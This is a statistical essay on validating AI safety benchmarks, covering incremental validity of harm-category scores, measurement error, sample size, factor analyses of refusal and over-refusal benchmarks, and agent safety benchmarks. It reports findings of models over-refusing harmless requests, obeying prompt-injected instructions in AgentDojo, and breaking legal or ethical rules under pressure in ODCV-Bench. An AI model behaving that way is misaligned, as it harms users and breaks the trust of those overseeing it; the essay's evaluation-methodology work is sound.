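In the first row, the category score adds almost nothing, even though it predicts the outcome nearly as well as the aggregate does. If it were related to the outcome only through the aggregate, its correlation with the outcome would be 0.50 × 0.85, or 0.425, and the actual correlation is only slightly higher, at 0.45. In the second row, the same calculation gives 0.25, so the category score must contain a good deal of information that the aggregate lacks, but adding it still reduces the typical error by less than 4%.

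There is no agreed threshold for a worthwhile gain. Hunsley and Meyer suggest looking at the semipartial correlation, which is the square root of the gain in $R^2$, and consider 0.15 to 0.20 reasonable for the third predictor in a regression. In the example, this correlation is 0.05 in the first row of the table and 0.23 in the second. They also cite a well-known result from hiring research. Tests of general mental ability correlated at 0.51 with job performance, and adding a sample of the actual work raised the combined correlation to 0.63. $R^2$ therefore rose from 0.26 to 0.40, a much larger gain than in either row of the table.

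The order of entry matters because the predictor entered first is credited with all the variance that both could explain. If the category score is entered first in the 0.85 case, it explains 0.203 of the variance and the aggregate adds 0.050. An evaluator should therefore fix the order in advance, starting with whatever is easiest to obtain. For AI models, that could be the previous release's misbehaviour rate or a general capability score. Hunsley and Meyer warn against stepwise regression, in which a program picks the order by how well each predictor happens to fit the sample.

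### Why the fit needs unseen models

With 30 models and an aggregate score that explains a quarter of the variance, adding a predictor made of random numbers raises $R^2$ by about 0.027 on average, more than ten times the true gain in the first row of the table. Schonemann and Heene simulated this problem with two predictors unrelated to the outcome. The combined correlation should have been zero, but it averaged 0.27 in samples of 25 and 0.16 in samples of 50.

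On unseen models, an extra predictor can do harm, because the regression has to estimate one more coefficient from the same data. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected squared error on a new model is proportional to

$$\frac{1 - R^2}{n - p - 2}$$

where $n$ is the number of models in the fit, $p$ is the number of predictors and $R^2$ is the true explained variance. In the 0.50 case, adding the category score improves predictions on average once the fit has about 18 models. In the 0.85 case, it takes more than 330. An evaluator with 100 models would do better to leave the category score out, even though its true gain is above zero.

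Readers comparing models also don't use regression weights. They are more likely to average the two scores or to rule out any model below some minimum on either. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) examined both methods in hiring and found that in some settings a second predictor adds nothing or makes the prediction worse. In the 0.85 case, the simple average of the two scores, once they are on the same scale, explains 0.244 of the variance, less than the aggregate explains alone. In the 0.50 case, the simple average explains 0.301, almost as much as the best weights do.

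### When the category is part of the aggregate

A category score usually counts towards the aggregate, which changes the meaning of the test. Take a benchmark with four equally weighted categories, and let $m$ be the average of the three categories other than $c$. The aggregate is then $a = (c + 3m)/4$, and a regression on the aggregate and the category score can be rewritten as

$$b_a a + b_c c = \tfrac{3}{4}\,b_a\, m + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\,b_a + b_c\right) c$$

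If $b_c$ is zero, the category keeps the weight it already has in the aggregate. The regression therefore tests whether a different weight would improve the prediction, so a category's prompts can be informative even when the gain is zero. For example, if all four categories predict the outcome equally well and correlate equally with each other, none of them has incremental validity over the aggregate, but evaluators would still lose information by dropping one.

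A gain can also mean a category deserves less weight. Suppose a category correlates at 0.85 with the aggregate, as before, but only at 0.30 with the outcome. Using both scores now raises $R^2$ to 0.306, a much larger gain than when the category's correlation with the outcome was 0.45. The regression gives the category a negative weight, which removes a part of the aggregate that has little to do with the outcome. HarmBench's copyright items might behave like this, since they depend so much on memorisation. Evaluators should report the sign of the weight along with the gain, or readers may conclude that the category is a good predictor of harm.

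If one instead compares the category with the average of the others, $m$, the category can improve the prediction just by adding prompts, so a gain is weaker evidence that it measures something distinct.

One can also test all the categories together. Davison, Davenport and colleagues (2015), in *Criterion-Related Validity*, describe a method for checking whether a set of subscores explains more of an outcome than a single total, and apply it to the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Hunsley and Meyer describe a similar analysis of a children's intelligence test, in which Watkins and Glutting predicted school achievement from each child's average across subtests. The prediction improved significantly when they added the shape of the profile, meaning which subtest scores were high and which were low, but not when they added how widely the scores varied.

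Such results are uncommon for exam subscores. Meijer and colleagues note a lack of evidence that subscores relate to outside criteria at all. *Constructing Subscores That Add Validity* (Biancarosa, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) suggests that part of the reason may be that subscores are usually divided by subject matter. Harm categories also divide items by subject matter, so a benchmark whose categories add nothing might still contain useful sub-metrics of another kind.

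### Noise in the aggregate

When an aggregate score is noisy, a redundant category score can appear to add information. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. Over 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of only 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. A spurious link remained in 92% of 10,000 repeat simulations.

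The same thing can happen with safety scores. Suppose that models differ in one trait, general safety, which correlates at 0.56 with the outcome. The aggregate and the category score both measure this trait, with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and independent errors. The category measures nothing distinct, but adding it to the regression raises $R^2$ from 0.251 to 0.265. More data makes it more likely that this gain will be mistaken for evidence that the category measures something distinct. A standard test would find the gain significant about 11% of the time with 30 models and about 80% of the time with 400, compared with the 5% that such a test is supposed to allow.

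The improvement in prediction from adding a category score is real, because two noisy measurements of a trait are better than one. Hunsley and Meyer say that this may be all that matters if the goal is accuracy. A developer who wants a better forecast can use the category score without caring why it helps, although adding more prompts of any kind to the aggregate could have the same effect. But the improvement doesn't show that the category captures a separate kind of safety that the aggregate misses.

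People often claim that a sub-metric adds information beyond the aggregate score after finding that both are significant in the same regression. But Westfall and Yarkoni find that two scores measuring the same trait are both significant more than 65% of the time in a sample of 300, if each has a reliability of 0.8 and the trait correlates at 0.5 with the outcome. A result where only the sub-metric is significant is also poor evidence that it predicts better than the aggregate. Showing that requires a direct test of the difference between them.

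Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat the true scores as unobserved and estimate measurement error together with the regression. These models need several measurements of each trait, such as scores on separate halves of the prompts. With only one score per trait, an analyst can assume different reliabilities and see how the result changes. Westfall and Yarkoni tried this with two personality questionnaires that both measure agreeableness. Each questionnaire predicted drug use beyond the other only if both had a reliability of at least 0.92, but their actual reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79. Ordinary regression would not have revealed this problem because it treats every predictor as free of error.

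### Many sub-metrics and little variation

Evaluators usually have many sub-metrics to try. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, recorded scores for subsets of the task in 363 cases and none in 91. If an evaluator runs independent tests on 20 useless sub-metrics, each with a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A reader who sees only the significant one can't tell it from a real finding. The evaluator can prevent this by naming the sub-metric before looking at the outcome data, by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of sub-metrics tried, or by confirming the result on new models.

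Holding out models helps only if the evaluator chooses the sub-metric without using them. If the evaluator tries 20 sub-metrics on the same ten held-out models and reports the best one, its result may be due to chance.

Saturation instead leaves little variation in aggregate scores to predict with. Suppose a correlation of 0.50 comes from a group of models with widely varying aggregate scores. If the standard deviation of those scores is half as large in a newer group, but the same straight line and scatter around it still apply, the correlation drops to 0.28 and explained variance falls from 25% to about 8%.

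Statisticians can correct a correlation upwards for this restricted range. Schonemann and Heene are sceptical because the correction relies on assumptions that researchers seldom check. In one GRE study, the correction raised a correlation from 0.25 to 0.50. The uncorrected correlation is also the relevant one for a customer choosing between today's models, because the corrected figure describes how well the test would separate those models from much worse ones.

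A category with harder prompts may improve the prediction simply because models still score differently on it after their aggregate scores have become too close to tell them apart. That is a good reason to look at the category, but harder prompts in the other categories might have helped just as much.

### How many models does the test need?

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. Here the effect is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between the category score and the outcome after removing what the aggregate predicts in each. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, with one control variable, the required number of independent models is roughly

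$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(\rho)}\right)^2 + 4$$

where $\rho$ is the partial correlation and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. In the 0.50 case from the table, the partial correlation is 0.27 and the test needs about 110 models. In the 0.85 case it is only 0.055, which calls for about 2,600. With 20 models, the test can reliably detect only partial correlations of about 0.60 or more, and few sub-metrics are likely to be that informative. Dividing the threshold by 20 to allow for 20 sub-metrics would raise the 110 to about 200.

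Small studies can't show that a sub-metric is useless. With 20 models and an observed partial correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about −0.45 to 0.45. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, notes this limitation in one of its own null results, which came from at most 20 models.

These numbers also assume that the aggregate has no measurement error. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated how many observations a structural equation model needs for 80% power when the control variable is noisy and overlaps heavily with the predictor of interest:

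| Partial correlation | Control with reliability 1.0 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | tens of thousands |

Even a fairly reliable control roughly doubles the requirement. A reliability of 0.8 made almost no difference when the overlap was small, but a sub-metric that is part of the aggregate will often overlap heavily with it.

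Models from the same developer are not independent either, since they often share training data, methods or a base model. If a dataset has $N$ models in groups of $g$, and models in the same group correlate at $\kappa$, the effective number of models is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (g-1)\kappa}$$

With 80 models, eight from each of ten developers, and a within-developer correlation of 0.4, the effective sample size is 80/3.8, or about 21. A sample that small can detect only very large effects. Adding more models from the same ten developers barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 10/0.4, or 25.

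The formula is exact for estimating an average. For a regression coefficient, $\kappa$ is roughly the product of two within-group correlations, one for the part of the category score that the aggregate can't predict and one for the regression's errors. If both are 0.4, the effective number rises to about 38. If the category score hardly varies among a developer's models, the figure of 21 is about right. Either way, evaluators should hold out whole developers when testing predictions on unseen models.

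### Choosing an outcome

If the outcome is measured unreliably, perhaps because each model has only a handful of confirmed incidents, all correlations with it shrink, even in a large study. Hunsley and Meyer recommend averaging over several occasions and sources, which for AI models could mean several months of use and more than one method of detecting harm.

They also warn about outcomes that share errors with a predictor. If teachers rate pupils' intelligence after seeing their test results, the test will seem to predict the ratings very well. Similarly, if one language model judges both the category's prompts and the conversations that define the outcome, its mistakes affect both measurements and inflate the correlation. The developer can cause the opposite problem by adding a filter wherever a category score is poor. The poor score may have been an accurate warning, but it will look like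 a bad predictor because the developer acted on it.

Researchers without deployment data may use a second benchmark as the outcome. This is risky because, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), safety benchmarks intended to measure the same concept often have correlations near or below zero. A category score that predicts results on another benchmark may be only weakly related to harm in actual use.

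### Validation without outcome data

Often there is no outcome to predict. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall et al., 2026) considers a Norwegian public agency that must choose between language models before anyone has built a labelled safety benchmark for its language and field. The paper proposes three checks that don't need labels and tests them with a tool called SimpleAudit. One language model, the auditor, holds a short conversation with the model under test, and another, the judge, rates the severity of any failure. The tool turns these ratings into a score from 0 to 100.

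The first check tested whether the score responds to a known difference in safety by comparing ordinary models with versions of the same size whose refusal behaviour had been disabled. Excluding the weakest auditors and judges, a random run of the ordinary version had an 89% to 100% chance of outscoring a random run of the altered one, depending on the model, auditor and judge.

The second check is whether scores depend more on the tested model than on the auditor or judge. The tested model accounted for 52% of the variance, the auditor for 28% and the judge for 25%. (Each percentage is calculated after excluding the variance explained by the other two factors, so the total can exceed 100%.) A harsh judge lowers every model's score, so much of its effect cancels out when the same judge scores both models in a comparison. The auditor's effect does not cancel in the same way. When Gautam and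 colleagues used GPT-5 as the auditor, even the safe models were pushed towards low scores, and the differences between them shrank sharply.

The third check is whether scores are stable across repeated runs. For ordinary models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, while the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. The second figure understates the error because those nine runs make up most of the ten-run average. If the runs are independent, the same data imply that a ten-run average is typically about 2.8 points away from the average over unlimited runs, and that the error in a difference between two models is about 3.9 points. Gautam and colleagues want to interpret differences of 5 to 20 points, and the smaller ones are close to that error.

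Evaluators can apply these checks to sub-metrics too. Gautam and colleagues ran them on Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that scores conversations on 38 dimensions. Several dimensions passed, including a rating of how concerning the model's behaviour was. Others failed, either because they measured something unrelated to safety or because the behaviour they were meant to measure never appeared. About a third of the dimensions provided most of the information for comparing models, and these fell into only a few clusters.

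A score that passes the checks can be used to compare models tested with the same scenarios, auditor, judge and settings. Gautam and colleagues compared two families of language models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. At the largest size, Borealis scored 6.0 points higher overall and had fewer critical failures (15.3% against 22.8%), but in the language category its critical failure rate was 3.8 points higher than Gemma's. The agency therefore has a reason to examine the language transcripts, but it can't tell from the checks whether the difference would matter to the public.

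A study cannot show incremental validity without an outcome to predict, and Gautam and colleagues make more modest claims accordingly. Their comparison with altered models also tests only one kind of safety. A program that counted refusals would probably distinguish the original models from the altered ones just as well. To test the score for a single category, evaluators could train a model to comply with weapons requests without changing its other behaviour, then check whether only the weapons score falls. That result would be good evidence that the sub-metric detects a specific failure, but not of how often the failure occurs after release.

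## Do different safety benchmarks measure the same thing?

HELM Safety averages the scores from five benchmarks, weighting them equally. If all five measure the same property, averaging them mainly reduces noise. If they measure different properties, two models with the same average may behave quite differently, so readers also need the individual benchmark scores.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave eight benchmarks to 192 models, which they believe makes theirs the largest study of its kind. For each benchmark, they used the two-parameter formula from item response theory to turn a model's passes and failures into one estimated trait. They then ran a factor analysis on the correlations between the eight traits, using the 134 models that had a valid verdict on every item. It produced three factors:

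| Benchmark | Items | What it tests | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 296 | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | 676 | Refusing harmful requests in unusual styles | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
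| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | Giving truthful answers | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | 520 | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | 200 | Handling health questions where harm depends on context | String matching | Contextual harm |

One factor explains 47% of the variance between models, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), so models that refuse more harmful requests tend to answer fewer harmless ones. Refusal strictness has a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but almost none with the truthfulness factor (0.01).

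The groups are less separate than the table suggests. AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56, so either their two factors are related or at least one of the benchmarks reflects more than its own factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also caution that the factor names summarize which benchmarks group together and are not validated concepts.

### Double-counting and the trade-off with over-refusal

An unweighted mean of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard counts refusing harmful requests twice and answering harmless ones once. If a developer made a model quicker to refuse everything, and it gained 10 points on each of the first two benchmarks and lost 15 on the third, the mean would rise by 1.7 points. With only one of the two harm benchmarks included, the mean would fall by 2.5 points.

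The correlations show the same thing across models. If the scores have equal spread, benchmark $j$ correlates with the mean of all the benchmarks at

$$r(s_j, \bar s) = \frac{\sum_i r_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sum_l r_{il}}}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between benchmarks $i$ and $j$, and each benchmark correlates at 1 with itself. For OR-Bench-Hard this is $(1 - 0.77 - 0.67)/\sqrt{1.90}$, or about −0.3, while HarmBench and SORRY-Bench each correlate with the mean at more than 0.8. A model with a better average is therefore likely to be worse at answering harmless requests, even though the average includes a test of exactly that. If one of the harm benchmarks is dropped, the mean correlates equally with the remaining two, at roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

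An average of all eight benchmarks has a similar problem. Their mean pairwise correlation is only 0.10, so by the Spearman–Brown formula their average has a reliability of 0.47 as a measure of whatever they share. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe five of the eight as tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and one, OR-Bench-Hard, as a test of over-refusal. If a model gained 10 points on each of the five, its score for answering harmless requests on OR-Bench-Hard could drop by 50 percentage points without lowering the average, provided the other two scores stayed the same.

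One statistical remedy is to reverse the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that a higher score means more refusals of harmless requests. The mean correlation among the three refusal benchmarks then rises from −0.18 to 0.78. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that an average of benchmarks aligned in this way is also much easier to estimate from a short test. But the average then measures strictness, and a program that refuses everything would get the top score, so it can be a bad guide to which model to use despite the higher correlation.

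The trade-off is also only partial. A correlation of −0.77 means strictness on harmful requests accounts for 59% of the variance in OR-Bench-Hard scores. Some of the remaining 41% is noise, but some probably reflects how well models tell harmful requests from ones that merely look harmful. Developers would want to improve that skill, and measuring it requires a separate score for each kind of request. The correlation looks a little weaker than the 0.89 that Cui and colleagues found among older models, although they used different harmful prompts.

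Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any aggregate. The case is strong for separating refusal from over-refusal but weaker for their other divisions.

### Two factors or three?

One factor is clearly too few, but the choice between two and three is close. The comparative fit index, for which 0.95 is the usual minimum, is 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. However, the three-factor model has 21 free parameters (the two-factor model has 15) to fit only 28 correlations among the eight benchmarks, so its good fit is not very surprising. A second index, the root mean square error of approximation, doesn't reach its threshold for a close fit with any number of factors.

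Parallel analysis decides how many factors to keep by comparing the eigenvalues with those of random tables. The variant that matches Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' method of factor analysis keeps three factors, and a variant based on principal components keeps two. Both variants assume that the models are unrelated, but 36 of the original 192 are from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. The effective sample is therefore smaller than the number of models, so the threshold for keeping the third factor was probably too low.

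Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted statistical models with one to four traits directly to the individual answers. Adding a second trait greatly improved predictions for AI models left out of the fit. Adding a third improved them about half as much, and a fourth added little. The two-trait model scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. They conclude that there are at least two dimensions and that they can't tell from their data whether there is a third.

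Another weakness of the truthfulness and contextual harm factors is that each rests on two benchmarks and so depends heavily on a single correlation. Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA correlate at 0.52, and AdvBench and Health-ORSC at 0.58. Neither pair is obvious, because Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both consist of harmful requests and so by content belong with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

The third factor may have more to do with how models phrase their responses than with how they handle harm, a possibility Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not discuss. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, in which a program searches the response for set words or phrases, such as "I cannot help with that". A model that declines in unusual words could be scored incorrectly on both.

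This is only a suspicion. If the benchmarks had paired up at random, one of the two pairs would have matched the string-matching pair about one time in 14, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. There is also evidence against the idea, because AdvBench and Health-ORSC do not share the strong trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard, which is Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' main reason for treating them as distinct. Errors in string matching could weaken that trade-off, but they would have to weaken it more than they weaken the 0.65 correlation with refusal strictness.

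Crude scoring can change results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared a keyword rule for spotting refusals with a language model judge, and found that the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. Re-scoring the stored AdvBench and Health-ORSC responses with a language model judge would take little work and would directly test the third factor, by showing whether the two benchmarks still group separately from the rest.

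### Same label, different rankings

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compares how 48 safety and capability benchmarks rank 53 models from 31 families. The researchers started with 56 benchmarks and labelled each with the concept it is meant to measure, such as refusal, bias or reasoning. They then dropped four that were saturated and four on which scores depended on whether models followed the answer format.

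Benchmarks with the same capability label ranked models more similarly than benchmarks with the same safety label did. For refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe content), the rank correlations between benchmarks with the same label varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative. The pattern held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

The researchers repeated the comparison with individual answers, checking whether a separate trait for each benchmark in a pair predicted hidden results better than a single shared trait. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a hidden pass gets a higher predicted probability than a hidden failure. For pairs with the same label, separate traits improved the AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. Both gains are modest, but the safety gain is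 nearly three times as large.

This does not show that capability labels are accurate. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other, so much of the agreement may come from a general ability that helps with everything. (Some safety benchmarks also tracked capability more closely than they tracked other safety benchmarks.)

The refusal benchmarks in the larger study correlate much less closely than HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do (0.89) because they are a more mixed group. They include multiple-choice questions, prompts in several languages and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both let the model answer freely and use a language model to judge the result. When the researchers clustered the benchmarks by similarity, a multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice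 tests rather than with the free-response refusal tests.

The influence of design is even clearer in bias tests. The study found that gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed better than gender scores from two different benchmarks, which is the opposite of what should happen if the tests measured gender bias and racial bias as such. BBQ's gender scores, for example, were more like its race scores than like another benchmark's gender scores.

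Gringras tested the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Measured safety was higher in the open-ended format, by 4.8 points on BBQ and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A different judge scored the open-ended answers, so these gaps reflect the whole testing procedure and not only the question format.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* also tries to separate the effects of format and concept statistically, across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. In a joint regression, two benchmarks' similarity depended about twice as much on a shared format as on a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). When the researchers distinguished only between language model judges and all other formats, the weight on format rose to 0.526 and the weight on concept fell to about zero. The second result is hard to interpret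 because, among these benchmarks, only refusal tests used language model judges. Sharing a format was therefore almost the same as both testing refusal or both testing ability, and the regression can't separate the effect of the judge from a real difference between refusal and ability.

Refusal and over-refusal were strongly opposed here too. Using separate traits instead of a shared one improved the AUC by 0.062 when a refusal benchmark was paired with an over-refusal benchmark, more than for any other pairing of labels. Separate traits could improve the AUC even if the two benchmarks measure opposite ends of one scale, because the study's type of shared trait cannot represent an inverse relationship unless one set of scores is reversed first. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis, which allows for negative relationships, puts both on the same factor.

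An average can be legitimate even when its components are only weakly correlated. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* gives the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not be correlated. Doctors combine them because each matters for the baby's health. A safety average could have the same justification, but somebody would have to defend its weights as a judgement about which harms matter most, and few readers would choose to count refusals five times and over-refusal once.

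### Agent benchmarks

An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested twelve models on four agent benchmarks:

- AgentHarm, in which a user asks for help with something harmful
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which hide malicious instructions in the data that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection
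- ODCV-Bench, which puts the agent under pressure to meet a target by breaking legal or ethical rules

They summarised the agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's coefficient of concordance,

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{k^2(m^3 - m)}$$

where $k$ is the number of benchmarks and $m$ the number of models. To get $S$, one adds up each model's ranks across the benchmarks, subtracts the average total, and sums the squared differences. $W$ is 1 if all the rankings are identical. For unrelated rankings it averages $1/k$, which is 0.25 here.

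Li and colleagues report a $W$ of 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results. The rounded scores in their paper give 0.15, or 0.19 with the standard correction for ties. By all three figures, the benchmarks agreed slightly less than unrelated rankings would on average (0.25), but the difference is well within the range of chance.

Some models' rankings reverse from one benchmark to another. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules least often on ODCV-Bench, in 12% of runs, but the injected instructions in AgentDojo succeeded against it every time. Grok 4.20 had the worst results on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the best on AgentDojo. Random error is unlikely to explain AgentDojo's ranking, because the models rank in much the same order in four of its five simulated workplaces. Li and colleagues suggest that highly capable models follow instructions well, including the injected ones.

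But the study provides little evidence about whether benchmarks *for the same risk* agree. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same risk, and ten of the 11 models tied for first place on InjecAgent with an attack success rate of zero, so its ranking has almost no information. AgentDojo, AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench test different risks, and there is no reason to expect a model that resists hidden instructions to also refuse to help a criminal. In the rounded scores, the rank correlation between AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench is about 0.3, while AgentDojo's correlations with those two are about −0.3 and −0.6.

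The sample is also too small to rule out moderate agreement in general. With 11 models and four benchmarks, $W$ must reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, which is equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.28. AgentHarm's ranking is noisy because each model did only 50 tasks. Ten of the 11 models complied fully with between 4% and 20% of them, and by the binomial formula, sampling error could account for more than half of the variance among those ten. The reversals are a good reason to look beyond a particular model's average, but they don't show that agent safety has no common component.

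### Would the average survive a change of benchmarks?

An average of loosely related benchmarks can still rank models dependably, if it covers enough of them and the models differ enough overall. The generalizability coefficient measures this. It is a form of reliability in which the luck of the draw includes the choice of benchmarks and other testing conditions, as well as the choice of prompts. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, define it as

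$$G = \frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma_o^2$ is the variance between models in the average score each would get over all the conditions of interest, and $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the variance from everything that changes their relative positions under the conditions actually used. A benchmark adds to $\sigma_\delta^2$ if it happens to suit one model, but not if it is equally hard for every model, because then it doesn't change the ranking.

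Gringras estimated this coefficient for an average of four safety benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, a test of sycophancy, and a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench. The study ran six models on them directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that manage a model's work, for example by dividing a task between several calls to it. For this design,

$$G = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MB}^2}{n_B} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_A} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MBA}^2}{n_B n_A}}$$

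where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models. The other terms are the variance from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks ($MB$), in particular scaffolds ($MA$), and in particular combinations of the two ($MBA$). The numbers of benchmarks and of ways to run the model, $n_B$ and $n_A$, are both four.

The October 2026 version of the paper estimates $G$ at 0.251 (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.879). At face value, this indicates poor reliability. It implies that models' long-run averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, while the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds typically shifts a model's position by about 4.5 points. Most of the error comes from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others. Even if every source of error shrank as benchmarks were added, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take at least 48 similar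 benchmarks instead of four.

The interval is so wide because the calculation uses only five models. (The sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, had no usable sycophancy results.) Gringras calculated it by bootstrapping, which means drawing five models at random from the five, with repeats allowed, and recomputing $G$, 10,000 times over. A draw contains only 3.4 different models on average, so the result depends heavily on which ones are left out. The study's 60,112 scored responses make each model's scores more precise, but they don't narrow the interval much because they don't add models. A textbook formula for five models and four benchmarks gives nearly the same range, from 0 to about 0.91. With 50 models and the same estimate, the upper end would drop to roughly 0.5.

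Reasonable changes to the analysis also change the estimate substantially. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can keep all six models, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions. The intervals for all three estimates start at zero and extend to at least 0.75.

The estimate of 0.251 therefore doesn't settle whether aggregate scores are reliable. The data are compatible with a coefficient of 0.85, which would be respectable for an exam, but equally with an average that gives no information about how models would rank on other benchmarks. Gringras concludes that the result doesn't support basing a release decision on a single composite score, which is fair, since anyone who relies on a score should be able to show that it is reliable. But the study isn't evidence that the separate benchmark scores are more reliable than their average, because the coefficient doesn't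 measure that.

The coefficient would be much higher for someone who cares only about these four benchmarks, because a model's particular strength on one of them would then count as a real difference rather than an error. Hardy and colleagues found a similar contrast in tests of agents' capabilities. Reliability was at least 0.93 on every benchmark for fixed combinations of a model and a scaffold, but it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models, regardless of scaffold.

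Averaging scores across benchmarks can work well when the benchmarks measure something in common. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine capability benchmarks, instead of one, would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of each one's peculiarities, but it cannot create a shared trait. We don't yet know whether safety benchmarks have enough in common for this to work. Finding out would require applying Gringras's design to dozens of models from many developers, with a set of benchmarks in which refusal tests don't outnumber all the others.

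## Do harm categories within a benchmark say more than its overall score?

Differences between models' average scores on HELM Safety come mostly from one of its five benchmarks, HarmBench. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the October 2025 scores of six leading models. Their HarmBench scores range from 0.40 for Grok 4 to 0.98 for GPT-5, but all six score at least 0.92 on each of the other four benchmarks. HarmBench scores have a correlation of 0.99 with the five-benchmark average. Ranking by the average is therefore almost the same as ranking by HarmBench, so it matters whether the HarmBench score hides differences between harm categories.

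Stewart and colleagues examined this question using HELM's results for 81 models. Average pass rates on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful prompts in XSTest were between 92% and 94%, which left too few failures to analyze individual items. The average on HarmBench was 67%, where a response passed only if both judges gave it full marks.

### One trait, three or seven

Stewart and colleagues used item response theory to compare three descriptions of the same answers. The first gives each model a single trait, a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. The second gives it a separate trait for each of three prompt types (199 standard, 99 contextual and 100 copyright items), and the third gives it one for each of the seven harm categories. They compared the descriptions by their log-loss on a randomly held-out fifth of the answers, using five random splits. They later removed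 the copyright items and compared one trait with two.

| Version | Items | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 67% chance of a pass every time | 398 | 0.634 | 53% |
| One trait (best version) | 398 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three prompt types | 398 | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven harm categories | 398 | 0.255 | 77% |
| One trait, no copyright | 298 | 0.293 | 75% |
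| Standard and contextual, no copyright | 298 | 0.278 | 76% |

The first row is a baseline calculated from the average pass rate. The last column is $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the log-loss. This equals the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the actual outcomes.

One trait predicts far better than the baseline, so HarmBench's items have a lot in common. Using a separate trait for each prompt type improves the predictions further in all five splits. Using the seven categories instead gains only another 0.003, half the standard deviation between splits, and requires 324 more estimates (four extra traits for each of 81 models).

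The seven categories do hardly better because the copyright items form a separate group in both versions, and the other six categories resemble each other. The traits for those six correlate with each other mostly at 0.65 to 0.85, but with the copyright trait at only 0.34 to 0.64. Once copyright has its own trait, a model's tendency to refuse cybercrime requests predicts fairly well its tendency to refuse requests about chemical weapons.

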